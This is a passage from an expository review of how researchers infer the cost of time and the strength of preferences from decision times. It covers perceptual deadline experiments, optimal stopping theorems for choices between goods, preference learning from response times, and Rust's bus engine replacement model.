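All four participants answered faster once the deadlines began. Response times fell by an average of 34.0% when there was no coherent motion and by 8.6% when the motion was strongest. Kira and colleagues left trials with deadlines out of this comparison because participants could answer those trials only if they were quick, which would make response times look shorter even if nobody had sped up. The deadlines ended fewer than 5% of trials instead of the expected 10%. Accuracy fell slightly in every participant, but the drop was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the data from all four.

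Three participants cut their mean response time by 15 to 40% in the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. Gradual improvement with practice could not explain such a sudden change. Closer attention is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have made the evidence less noisy. When there is no coherent motion, only noise carries the total to a limit, so participants with less noisy evidence would have taken longer on those trials.

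Three participants slowed down again after the deadlines ended, but their bounds did not return to their original height. The first and last phases had identical schedules, so an observer who analysed them separately, as in 2012, would conclude that watching had become more costly. Kira and colleagues suggest that the participants may still have believed time could be costly, or expected the conditions to change again. If so, the observer would have mistaken a belief about the task for an internal cost.

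### Estimating the bound without assuming its shape

Drugowitsch and colleagues built their bound from ten adjustable bumps, but the method in the 2025 experiment has no parameters for the bound. If the drift is known, the bound determines how many decisions end at each moment, so an observer can work out the bound from the decision times.

Suppose 1,000 trials begin with a running total of zero. The calculation moves every total forward by one short time step, which spreads the totals out. If 20 decisions in the data ended in that step, the two limits must lie just inside the 20 totals furthest from zero. The calculation removes those 20 trials, moves the other 980 forward by another step, and sets the limits again to match the number of decisions in that step. Raising the limits always reduces the number of trials that stop, so only one height fits at each step. In practice, a computer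 tracks probabilities instead of individual trials, in steps of half a millisecond. It moves the evidence forward separately for each coherence but matches the total number of decisions across all coherences.

The calculation needs three numbers: the strength of the evidence at a given coherence, and the average and spread of the non-decision time. Given these, it produces a bound and a probability for each observed answer and response time. A search then finds the three numbers that make the data most probable. The fitted model reproduced the differences in speed and accuracy between coherences well for all four people. This is a better test than the fit to the overall distribution of decision times, which is not evidence for the model because the method sets the bound to match that distribution.

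The estimated bounds fell during the trial in each of the first two phases. With deadlines, they were lower and fell more steeply. When Kira and colleagues put the new bound into the model of the first phase and left everything else unchanged, this change accounted for nearly all of the drop in response time.

With 1,000 trials per coherence, the method recovered the true bounds of simulated viewers, whether those bounds were constant, fell exponentially or rose and fell in waves. It also recovered the wavy bounds from 200 trials per coherence, about as many as each phase supplied, across a range of evidence strengths and non-decision times.

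The method slightly underestimates the spread of non-decision time, because it subtracts the same non-decision time from every trial and smooths the resulting decision times over roughly a tenth of a second. This hardly affects the bound, though the smoothing could blur a very sudden change in it. The method has little data to match near the start and end of the range of decision times, so the researchers showed the bounds only between the 1st and 99th percentiles. The simulated viewers had the same drift on every trial of a given coherence, so the tests don't show what the method would recover from someone whose attention wandered. Wandering attention is one of the rival explanations for an apparently falling bound.

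### A model that can fail

A freely fitted internal cost c(t) could have explained any result. If a participant had ignored the deadlines and kept the old bound, an observer could have concluded that watching had become less unpleasant by exactly enough to offset the risk of cancellation. If a participant had slowed down, a larger drop in internal cost would have explained it.

Kira and colleagues ruled out such explanations by setting the internal cost to zero, so the only costs of time in their optimal policy were the lost reward ρ and, when there were deadlines, the risk of cancellation. They took the payoffs and delays from the experiment, and the strength of the evidence and the average non-decision time from each person's fitted model. The policy then predicted a bound for each person in each phase, with no free parameters. The bounds fell in the second phase, as predicted.

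Participants responded faster in the second phase, but this alone does not show that they weighed costs and benefits. Their response times were shorter just after a cancelled trial and then gradually lengthened over trials without one. Someone who sped up after each cancellation and relaxed in between would also have become faster in the second phase, without estimating the cost of time.

Other researchers restrict the cost for the same reason. Malhotra and colleagues set it to zero, and *Normative decision rules in changing environments* keeps it constant. The latter paper applies its model to an experiment in which 15 tokens jumped one by one from a central target to one of two others, and people predicted which of the two would end up with more. After the prediction, the remaining tokens moved faster, so an early answer saved time. For most people, the optimal stopping model with added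 noise fitted better than a constant bound or a simple urgency rule.

That model is still somewhat flexible, because the researchers fitted the constant cost and the value of a correct answer separately for each person. The fitted values also differed between a version of the task in which the remaining tokens moved slowly and one in which they moved fast. The researchers speculate that people value rewards differently when rewards come at a different rate. But if the fitted values measured stable preferences, they should have been the same in both versions. Fitting them may have hidden some of the mismatch between people's behavior and the model's predictions.

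### How little a wrong bound costs

With the bounds they used, the four participants would have earned an average of 99.2% of the best possible points rate both before and during the deadlines, varying by 0.7 percentage points. Three of the four would have earned less with deadlines if they had kept their old bounds. The fourth would have lost nothing by keeping the old bounds but sped up anyway.

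A score of 99% is not strong evidence that the participants had no internal cost, because many different bounds would score almost as well. The table illustrates this for one known difficulty, a drift of 1, using the points from the experiment and three seconds per trial for the interval, other delays and non-decision time. It shows the effect of multiplying the best constant bound on the total by various factors, and the internal cost that an observer would infer from each.

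| Height of the bound relative to the best | Accuracy | Mean decision time (s) | Share of the best points rate | Inferred internal cost (points per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 0.38 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 0.86 | 90.6% | 0.92 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 93.3% | 1.14 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.17 | 95.6% | 1.40 | 99% | −0.09 |
| 1.50 | 98.1% | 1.90 | 94% | −0.21 |

A person who earns 99% of the maximum could be taking 0.92 seconds to decide or 1.40. The inferred internal cost could therefore be anywhere from roughly minus half to plus half of the best rate, which is about 0.21 points per second. The score shows that the participants wasted few points, but they could still have had a sizeable internal cost or some enjoyment of watching.

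The same problem appears in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, where people judged which direction they were moving from sight, bodily sensation or both. All but one achieved more than 90% of the best reward rate, although their bounds were well below the best ones. The median was 93.7% assuming no cost for watching, 95.4% assuming a cost of 0.1 per second and 95.1% assuming 0.2, so the size of the assumed cost made almost no difference to how close to optimal people appeared.

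The shape of the bound may matter even less than its height. In *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) compared the best changing bound with the best constant one in a simulated task where each further observation had a known cost. The constant bound earned at least 95% of the maximum across 85% of the range of difficulties when the cost rose during the trial, and across 95% of the range when it fell. For choices between more than two options, *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* reports families of differently shaped bounds that earn close to the maximum.

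### Why people's bounds differ

The optimal policy gave the four participants similar bounds, but their actual bounds had distinct shapes. Kira and colleagues tested whether these differences were stable. They stretched or shrank all four first-phase bounds, in height and in time, to fit each person's answers and response times from the second phase. For three people, their own earlier bound fit best, and for the fourth, it fit second best. Random rankings would produce a result at least this good 5 times in 256, or about 2% of the time. The researchers call the finding preliminary because there were only four participants.

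Stable differences between people could come from different internal costs. One person might tire quickly while another watches the first second without effort. An observer can always find a cost curve that makes a person's bound optimal. People may also value accuracy for its own sake. The review *Of monkeys and men* cites experiments in which some people set higher bounds than would maximise their reward rate, at least before they knew the task well.

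The differences could also be harmless habits. If two bounds earn nearly the same number of points, trial and error gives a person little reason to switch. In the experiment on judging direction of movement, people's bounds were furthest from the best ones where the reward rate was flattest, as one would expect if they had improved by small steps and stopped early. Internal costs alone would not explain this pattern. But on the whole, everyone's bounds were too low, which suggests a more systematic cause in addition to incomplete learning.

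In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) observed the bound more directly. Sixty people watched a pigeon wander across a screen and predicted which of two piles of seed it would reach. The pigeon's position was the accumulated evidence, so the researchers could measure the bound from its position when a person decided, after allowing for the delay in pressing the key. Each block of trials allowed 600 steps in total, and a correct answer earned one coin.

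When errors went from costing nothing to costing four coins, a low bound became very expensive, and people raised theirs. In the next block, the penalty for an error was 30 steps instead of four coins. The height of the bound then made little difference to earnings, and people did not change it systematically. People with high bounds in one block also tended to have high bounds in the next (correlations of 0.68 and 0.63). Kalburge and colleagues conclude that people settle for a bound that is good enough. But a lasting dislike of errors or of waiting could produce the same correlations.

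A better test would use both phases of the deadline experiment. One could infer each person's internal cost from the sessions without deadlines, add the known cost of cancellation, and calculate the best bound for the sessions with deadlines. If the shapes inferred for each person reflect real costs, this bound should fit the deadline sessions better than one calculated with no internal cost. It should also fit better than a rescaled version of the old bound, which is what one would expect if the person had only sped up a habit.

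## Choices between goods: any stopping rule fits some cost

The experimenter knows the correct answer in the moving-dots task, but when someone chooses between two snacks, the better one is whichever that person would enjoy more, and nobody else can check. An observer who wants to infer the cost of time from such choices must also find out what each snack is worth to the chooser. Economists have proved that, for such choices, almost any way of stopping is the best one for some cost of time, so an inferred cost cannot by itself show that people stop at the right moment.

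### Learning how much better one option is

In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki modelled a chooser who is unsure of the value of two goods and incurs a constant cost for each second of thought. They published a revised version as *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018). Thinking about a good produces a noisy signal that drifts at a rate equal to the good's value. Subtracting one signal from the other gives a running total, like the one for the dots, whose drift is the difference in value. Before thinking, the chooser expects both values to come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ₀. On stopping, the chooser takes the good that seems better and receives its value.

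With the dots, weak motion makes the direction hard to judge, but a wrong answer always costs the same. With goods, a small difference in value makes the evidence weak and also makes a mistake cheap. A chooser whose total is still near zero after a long time can infer that the goods are about equally good, and should simply pick one. The best bound on the total therefore falls to zero, in the long run in proportion to 1/t. For late decisions it is approximately

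b(t) = 1 / [2c·(1/σ₀² + t/α²)]

where c is the cost per second and α is the amount of noise in each signal. If σ₀ and α are both 1 and the cost is 0.1 per second, the chooser stops when the total reaches about 1 after four seconds, or 0.5 after nine. Dividing the total by 1 + t gives the estimated difference in value, so one good has to seem better by 0.2 after four seconds but only by 0.05 after nine. Doubling the cost would halve all these numbers.

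The bound falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, when the chooser knows how much is at stake and is unsure only of the strength of the evidence, as with the dots. With goods, the estimated difference at which the chooser stops always shrinks, but the same total implies a smaller difference as time passes, so the bound on the total can rise for a while before it falls.

### Slow choices and accuracy

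Suppose a person chooses many times between the same two goods, whose values differ by μ. A choice is accurate if the person picks the good they rated higher beforehand or, without ratings, the good they pick more often. As with dots of a single coherence, the log odds of an accurate choice at time t are 2μ·b(t), where b(t) is the bound and the noise has a variance of 1 per second. Fudenberg and colleagues prove from this relation that accuracy falls with decision time if and only if the bound falls. Accuracy stays level if the bound is level, and rises if the bound rises.

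When choices between different pairs of goods are pooled, late decisions come mostly from pairs that are close in value. As with mixed coherences, accuracy can therefore fall with decision time even if the bound is constant. If the chooser stops optimally under a constant cost of time and has correct expectations about the goods, pooled accuracy never rises with decision time, even while the bound on the total is rising.

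The evidence for a falling bound is stronger for choices between goods than for perceptual judgements. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that a model needs a falling bound to explain why, for the same difference in rating, choices that agree with people's ratings are usually faster than choices that contradict them. Malhotra and colleagues describe a reanalysis of six perceptual experiments, five of which favoured a fixed bound.

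### A cost for every bound

The 1/t bound follows from a constant cost. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost can change during the decision, every finite bound is optimal for some cost of time. Their theorem applies to a chooser who has the normal expectations described above, or who knows the size of the difference but not which good is better. The same bound must apply to both goods. The chooser can stop only at a finite set of moments, however close together, and must choose by the last of them. The cost depends only on elapsed time, but it can change with time in any way.

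The proof uses the same backward calculation as for the dots, and sets the cost of each look equal to what that look is worth to a chooser exactly at the bound. Stopping depends only on the lead, which is how much better the favoured good currently seems. As with the dots, another look is worth less to a chooser with a larger lead. This remains true when the chooser can continue looking afterwards, because a larger lead now makes a larger lead later more likely.

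The table shows this construction for three invented choosers, with σ₀ and α equal to 1. Each may choose after one, two or three seconds. All three stop after one second if the lead is at least 0.5, but they require different leads to stop after two seconds.

| Lead required after 1 s | Lead required after 2 s | Cost of the second second | Cost of the third second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
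| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The first chooser settles for less as time passes, and the third becomes more demanding. Both stop optimally if their costs are the ones in the table. Assuming that time must be costly would not rule out either chooser, because the total cost of time calculated from a bound is never negative.

The 2015 paper's introduction claims that a suitable cost can justify any stopping region, but the theorem covers only people who stop once one good seems far enough ahead of the other. No cost that depends only on time would make it optimal to stop when the goods seem close and keep thinking when one seems far ahead. Still, optimal stopping rules out few patterns that an experimenter is likely to see.

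Drugowitsch and colleagues showed that a given bound implies only one cost curve, and by this theorem, such a curve always exists. The calculation would work just as well for someone who stops out of habit, or for a bound that an experimenter made up. A fitted c(t) therefore restates the bound as a cost, and it is evidence of optimal stopping only if it also predicts something that the observer did not use to fit it. Kira and colleagues attempted such a prediction by fixing the internal cost at zero and calculating how deadlines should move the bound.

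### What a constant cost predicts

Fudenberg and colleagues accept that optimal stopping alone imposes essentially no restrictions on behaviour. They reply that the model does restrict behaviour when assumptions about beliefs are combined with assumptions about cost, and that the cost needed to justify a particular bound may be implausible. In the table, the third chooser's cost would have to drop by 99% from one second to the next, which is hard to believe of someone choosing a snack.

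Assuming a constant cost makes the model testable. Besides the 1/t bound, the model then predicts that a person with a higher cost will decide sooner and will be no more accurate, and usually less accurate, at any given decision time. This explains how each person's quick decisions can be their better ones even though quick people make more mistakes. People who find thinking costly decide quickly and carelessly, but anyone can be both quick and accurate when the choice is easy.

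The 2018 paper tested the model on data that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010. Thirty-nine people fasted for three hours, rated 70 foods from −10 to +10, and then made 100 choices between pairs of foods. Afterwards they had to stay for half an hour and eat the food they chose in one randomly selected trial. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted a bound of the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant if h is zero. For 36 of the 39 people, h differed significantly from zero. This bound also fitted 30 of them better than one that falls exponentially.

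These results are better evidence for a falling bound than for a constant cost. The exact optimal bound for each person fitted about as well as the exponential one, and there was too little data for a serious comparison. A more direct check was also inconclusive, because only 12 people showed a significant difference in mean decision time between accurate and inaccurate choices, although all 12 were faster on average when accurate.

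The analysis also treats each person's ratings as exact values. If someone's liking for a food varied from one trial to the next, the drift would vary too, and a level bound could look like a falling one. The observer can infer the cost of a second from the data only in rating points, because they cannot determine how much enjoyment one point represents.

### Testing the drift-diffusion model without a cost

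An observer can also test whether a drift-diffusion model describes someone's choices at all, without explaining why the bound has its shape. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) presents a statistical test that uses many choices between the same two goods and allows any symmetric bound.

The test first calculates the only drift and bound that could have produced the data. At each decision time, take the accuracy p(t) and compute (2p − 1)·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for evenly split choices and grows as they become more one-sided. Let Ī be the average of this quantity over all decisions and T̄ the mean decision time. Then

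μ = √( Ī / 2T̄ )  and  b(t) = ln( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) / 2μ

For the earlier viewer, who was right 80% of the time and took 0.416 seconds on average, these formulas give the drift of 1 and the bound of 0.693. The drift is high when choices are fast or one-sided, and the bound rises with accuracy.

The second step simulates a drift-diffusion model with this drift and bound and compares its decision times with the observed ones. If the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain, the test rejects the model. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time at every decision time and takes 0.416 seconds on average, but never takes longer than 0.6 seconds. The model predicts that one decision in twenty will take more than 1.07 seconds. Changing the bound cannot remove this mismatch, because the accuracy has already determined the bound.

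Comparing several pairs of goods gives two more checks. The bound should be the same for every pair, and the drifts should add up. If the drift is 0.5 for an apple over a banana and 0.3 for a banana over a biscuit, it should be 0.8 for an apple over a biscuit.

A person can pass the test with a bound that serves no purpose, so the test can't show whether stopping is optimal. Failure may be due to a drift or starting point that varies. Non-decision time can also distort the estimates, since the formulas require only the time spent gathering evidence. If sensing and moving added 0.3 seconds to each of the 80% viewer's decisions, the calculated drift would fall from 1 to 0.76 and the calculated bound would rise from 0.69 to 0.91.

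The test can reject the model only because the model restricts the noise. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the total may move in any way, the model fits all possible data. On each trial, the total could climb in a straight line and reach the limit at the moment the person chose.

### Values inferred from response times

Other researchers assume a rule for how people stop and use decision times to infer what the goods are worth. A large difference in value gives a high drift, so the total reaches the bound quickly. A fast choice therefore suggests a strong preference. People spend longest on the choices that matter least to them because they have to compare two goods before they can discover that the goods are nearly equal.

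The table shows the predictions for a constant bound of 1 and noise of variance 1 per second.

| Difference in value | Choices of the better good | Mean decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices change a lot from row to row among weak preferences but hardly at all among strong ones, and the reverse is true of decision times. Suppose an observer has 20 choices from which to tell whether a difference is 2 or 4. A person with a difference of 2 would have a 70% chance of picking the better good all 20 times, so the choices would probably not settle the question. The mean decision times would differ by about three standard errors, which is usually enough to distinguish 2 from 4.

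Response times can also help when the observer does not trust any particular model of noise. Suppose a person's tastes fluctuate. On 60% of occasions x seems better than y by 1 unit, and on the other 40% y seems better by 2. The person picks x more often, although y is better by 0.2 on average. The choices alone would mislead an observer who assumed the fluctuations were symmetric. But the choices of y should be noticeably quick, because the perceived difference is larger when y seems better.

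Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume only that a larger difference at the moment of choice produces a faster response, apart from some technical conditions. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. The data reveal that x is at least as good as y if

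F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)]·F(x)(t)  for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, at every decision time, the person must have made at least as many choices of x as of y by then. The example with fluctuating tastes fails this condition because the early choices are all for y, so the observer rightly draws no conclusion.

If the fluctuations are symmetric, response times can also rank two goods that the person never compared. If the person prefers z to both x and y, the difference in value is larger in the pair where they choose z faster. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the right measure of speed is a percentile that depends on the choices, rather than the mean or median. If the person picks z over x on 80% of occasions, the observer should use the time by which 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of those z choices have occurred. If the person picks z over y on 60% of occasions, the fraction is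 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If the fluctuations also have the same distribution for every pair, the observer can predict exactly how often the person would choose x over y.

### Learning preferences from human comparisons

Machine-learning researchers can use this extra information. Recommender systems, robots and language models often learn what people want by asking them to choose between two options. Each choice reveals little about how strong the preference is, so the system may need a great many of them. Response times take almost no extra effort to collect.

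*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time (2024)* combines choices and response times. The system selects which comparisons to ask for, and an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. Response times sped up learning for comparisons with a strong preference but added little, and did no harm, when the preference was weak, which is consistent with the table above.

*Preference Learning with Response Time (2025)* proposes a training method in which small errors in the system's model of response times do not bias the learned values. *ResponseRank (2025)* also uses response times to learn the strength of preferences, and argues that knowing their strength as well as their order helps a learned model generalise. It points out that people make similar inferences, for example in bargaining games, where they judge how much others want something by how long the others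 hesitate.

### When a change in the cost of time looks like a change in preference

Response times measure the strength of a preference only in relation to the bound. For a constant bound θ, the earlier formula for mean decision time can be rearranged as

(2p − 1) / E[T] = μ / θ

The left-hand side contains only choices and times. It doubles if either the difference in value doubles or the person halves the bound.

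Suppose a person chooses between two goods whose values differ by 1, using a bound of 1. The person picks the better good 88% of the time, after 0.76 seconds on average. Later the person is in a hurry and lowers the bound to 0.5. Accuracy drops to 73% and the mean decision time to 0.23 seconds. If the person knows the size of the difference and stops optimally, this change in the bound means that the total cost of time has risen from 0.18 to 0.46 per second. The next table shows what four observers would conclude about the difference in value, which has not changed.

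| What the observer uses | Difference inferred before | Difference inferred after |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, bound assumed to be 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean time only, bound assumed to be 1 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Average choice divided by mean time, bound assumed to be 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Choices and times, bound free to change | 1 | 1 |

The first two observers disagree about whether the preference became weaker or stronger, which shows that the bound moved. The fourth observer gets the right answer by using the statistical test's formula for the drift. But this method requires many choices between the same two goods under the same conditions, and a system that learns from human comparisons may show each pair to a person only once.

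The bound can move without any deadline. Tajima and colleagues found that in a series of choices the best bound depends on how good the options are on average, even though the choice between two goods depends only on their difference in value. Better goods raise the reward rate ρ, so people should choose faster, and an observer who assumed the bound had not changed would think their preferences had become stronger. Fudenberg and colleagues note that people should also spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches with the same difference in value, because they expect houses to vary more.

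The inferred order of values can be wrong when the bound changes from one comparison to the next. A change by the same factor in every comparison would only rescale the values. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 1.2. The person compares A with B early in a session, with a bound of 1, and A with C later, with a bound of 0.5. An observer who assumes a bound of 1 throughout infers a difference of 1 between A and B and 1.6 between A and C, and wrongly concludes that B is better than C. The percentile rule also gives the wrong order here, because the relevant times are about 0.26 seconds for A over B and 0.16 seconds for A over C. The guarantee in *Preference Learning with Response Time* covers small errors in the model of response times, so it does not cover a bound that halves.

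Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' condition for a single pair is much safer. In a drift-diffusion model with a symmetric bound, the better good is the more likely choice at every decision time, whatever the shape or height of the bound. This holds even if the person's bound varies between trials. An observer who knows nothing about the cost of time can therefore learn which of two goods a person prefers, but not how strongly.

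## Bus engine replacement: costs inferred from when a manager acts

Economists run the same calculation backwards for decisions made over months. A viewer of moving dots waits to get better evidence, whereas someone maintaining a machine waits to put off a large expense while the machine wears out. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, who decided each month which buses needed a new engine. From mileages and replacement dates, Rust inferred how quickly Zurcher thought running costs rose as an engine aged. Rust's model is a dynamic discrete choice model, in which a person repeatedly chooses among a few options and each choice affects the situations they face later.

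### The buses and the model

Rust had monthly odometer readings and maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. He estimated costs from the 104 most recently purchased buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions, only 60 of them to replace an engine. Replacing an engine cost $9,499 on the newer buses and $7,513 on those built in 1975. Yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines sooner, after about 200,000 miles on average, compared with 257,000 for the 1975 buses. If he was acting sensibly, running costs must have risen faster on the newer buses. Rust had no data on running costs, which include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down, so he inferred them from the timing of replacements.

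Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, r(x) the expected running cost for the month, and K the cost of a replacement. The values of keeping and replacing the engine are

v₀(x) = −r(x) + β·E[V(x′)]  and  v₁ = −K − r(0) + β·E[V(x″)]

where x′ and x″ are next month's mileage after keeping and after replacing, and V is the value of a bus to a manager who always makes the best choice. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures patience. With a β of 0.99, a dollar next month counts as much as 99 cents now. Discounting keeps the total value finite, so the model does not need the charge ρ for each unit of time.

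If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher's replacements ranged from 82,400 miles to 387,300. Rust could have treated this variation as error, but the model assumes that the manager makes no errors. He assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that the records left out. For example, a driver might report that a bus was running smoothly, or the workshop might have no free bay. Rust represented this information by two random shocks, ε₀ and ε₁, which are added to the values of keeping and replacing. This gives the Bellman equation

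V(x) = E[max{ v₀(x) + ε₀,  v₁ + ε₁ }]

Rust assumed that the shocks follow a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the extreme value distribution, and that one month's shocks do not depend on the last month's once mileage is known. The probability of a replacement is then

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(v₀(x) − v₁))

The probability that the manager replaces the engine is 50% when the two options are equally good and 5% when keeping the engine is better by 3 units. The shocks set the size of a unit, and the observer needs a known price to convert units into dollars.

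To estimate the costs, Rust divided mileage into 90 bands of 5,000 miles and chose trial values for K and for the rise in running cost per band. He used a computer to solve the Bellman equation for those values, which gave the probability of replacement in each band and therefore the probability of all of Zurcher's decisions. He repeated this with other values until he found the ones that made those decisions most probable.

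### The estimated costs

Rust repeated the estimation for a very patient manager, with a monthly β of 0.9999, and for one who ignores the future, with a β of 0. The table shows his estimates in dollars, converted using the known replacement costs.

| Buses | Discount factor | Replacement cost (units) | Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 0.9999 | 11.73 | $3.91 |
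| Newer | 0 | 8.30 | $126 |
| 1975 | 0.9999 | 10.08 | $1.71 |
| 1975 | 0 | 7.64 | $70 |

Rust gives the first figure as $3.75, though his published estimates imply $3.91. Either way, running costs appear to rise about twice as fast on the newer buses, which would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines sooner. The estimates are imprecise, and for the newer buses the standard error is more than a third of the slope. Unseen circumstances also mattered a lot. For the patient manager, each shock on a newer bus has a standard deviation of about $1,040, while 300,000 miles of wear add only $235 to the monthly running cost.

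The patient model fitted the data somewhat better, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the 1975 ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) corrected discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and found essentially the same p-values. But Rust could not say how patient Zurcher was, because changing β to 0.98 or 0.999999 hardly affected the fit. When he let the computer search for β, the estimate tended towards 1. Rust suggests that Zurcher may have been minimising his average cost over the long run, which would correspond to maximising the reward rate in the dots task.

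Even the evidence against complete impatience depends on assuming that running costs rise in a straight line. For all 104 buses together, the patient model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was higher than the impatient model's by 6.4 with a straight line and by 1.4 with a quadratic curve. With a cubic curve, the impatient model fitted very slightly better. When running costs could take any value in each band, the two models fitted equally well.

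Rust therefore also relied on information from outside the replacement records. He thought the impatient model's costs were implausible because, under them, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. He also showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which best described his decisions. Zurcher picked the ones that levelled off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. The patient model produces curves like these when running costs rise in a straight line or more slowly.

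The data for the newer buses contradicted the assumption that shocks in successive months are unrelated, perhaps because some buses had lasting faults or strengths that the records did not show.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

Solving the Bellman equation for every trial set of costs was slow on the computers of the 1980s. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid it. They proved that if the observer knows the distribution of the shocks, the frequency of each choice reveals how much better one option is than another. For Rust's shocks, the formula for P(x) can simply be turned round:

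v₁ − v₀(x) = ln( P(x) / (1 − P(x)) )

The frequencies also give the value of the future, because V(x) = v₁ − ln P(x). If a manager always replaces the engine at mileage x, P(x) is 1 and the option of keeping it adds nothing to the value of replacing it. The less often the manager replaces it at that mileage, the more that option must be worth.

Suppose a bus has only two mileage states, low and high. If the manager keeps a low-mileage engine, it has an even chance of being in the high state next month. A high-mileage engine stays in the high state until the manager replaces it, and the next month then begins in the low state. A month with a replacement costs K in either state, and a month without one costs nothing at low mileage and r at high mileage. Suppose also that the manager replaces the engine in 10 of 100 low-mileage months and 50 of 100 high-mileage months, and that β is 0.9.

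At low mileage, replacing is worse than keeping by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 units. At high mileage, the two are equally good. The value of starting a month with low mileage instead of high is ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. These numbers are enough to find both costs:

1. At low mileage, replacing the engine raises the chance of low mileage next month from ½ to 1. This is worth 0.9 × ½ × 1.61 = 0.72. Replacing is still worse by 2.20, so K = 2.92.
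2. At high mileage, replacing the engine makes low mileage next month certain, when it would otherwise be impossible. This is worth 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45, which must equal K − r for the two options to be equally good. So r = 1.47.

The observer can infer the values from the manager's choices without solving for the best policy. Hotz and Miller applied the method to married couples' decisions about contraception and sterilisation, using an American survey from 1975. Sterilisation ends the sequence of choices, so they needed only the choice frequencies one period ahead.

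The shortcut requires a lot of data in every state. Zurcher replaced an engine in fewer than 1% of bus-months, so many of Rust's 90 mileage bands would contain no replacements, and the formula would imply that replacement is infinitely bad there. Hotz and Miller deal with sparse data by averaging over similar situations. The shortcut also requires the observer to see everything that has a lasting effect on the choice. Rust's slower method can in principle handle a hidden lasting influence if the observer models it.

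### Two managers who act alike

The calculation took β to be 0.9, but any other value fits the frequencies equally well. A manager with a β of 0 ignores the benefit of low mileage next month, so a replacement rate of 10% at low mileage means that K is 2.20. At high mileage the two options are equally good, so r is also 2.20. This manager thinks replacement costs less and high mileage costs more than a manager with a β of 0.9 does, but both replace engines equally often. Rust's estimates also have a lower K and a much steeper rise in running costs when β is 0.

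An observer who knew only the price of an engine could not tell the two managers apart. If an engine costs $8,000, the patient manager's running cost at high mileage is about $4,030 a month and the impatient manager's is $8,000 a month. An observer who also knew the true running cost could work out β, but Rust could not measure breakdowns or lost goodwill, which are part of that cost.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that an observer must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the payoff of one reference action in every state. Only one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the choices. If the observer changes any of the three assumptions, another set of payoffs will fit just as well. Rust had stated the general result in 1994 that choices alone do not identify these models. The example shows why, since two choice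 frequencies are only enough to determine two costs.

In the dots task, the experimenter sets the reward for stopping, so the observer starts from a known payoff. For the bus, the observer can use replacement as the reference action if it costs the same at every mileage. The observer can also set the running cost of a low-mileage engine to zero, because adding the same amount to every payoff in every month changes no choices.

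The distribution of the shocks matters most for rare choices. A monthly replacement probability of 0.1% means that keeping the engine is better by 6.9 units if the shocks have Rust's distribution, but by 5.6 units if they are normal with the same variance. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) cites a result by Norets and Tang that every discount factor remains possible if the observer assumes almost nothing about this distribution, even when the payoffs follow a simple formula.

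### When the reference payoff changes the prediction

Suppose a worn engine is harder to remove, so replacing it costs one unit more at high mileage than at low. A third manager, also with a β of 0.9, could then have replacement costs of 3.37 at low mileage and 4.37 at high, and a running cost of 2.02 at high mileage. This manager would also replace 10% of low-mileage engines and 50% of high-mileage ones each month.

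Now the company announces that it will scrap the bus at the end of the month, whatever state its engine is in. The costs for the month stay the same, but a new engine no longer has any future benefit.

| Manager | β | Cost of replacing at low and high mileage | Running cost at high mileage | Replacement rate before the announcement (low, high) | Rate in the last month (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
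| Impatient | 0 | 2.20, 2.20 | 2.20 | 10%, 50% | 10%, 50% |
| Patient, equal replacement costs | 0.9 | 2.92, 2.92 | 1.47 | 10%, 50% | 5%, 19% |
| Patient, worn engine costs more | 0.9 | 3.37, 4.37 | 2.02 | 10%, 50% | 3%, 9% |

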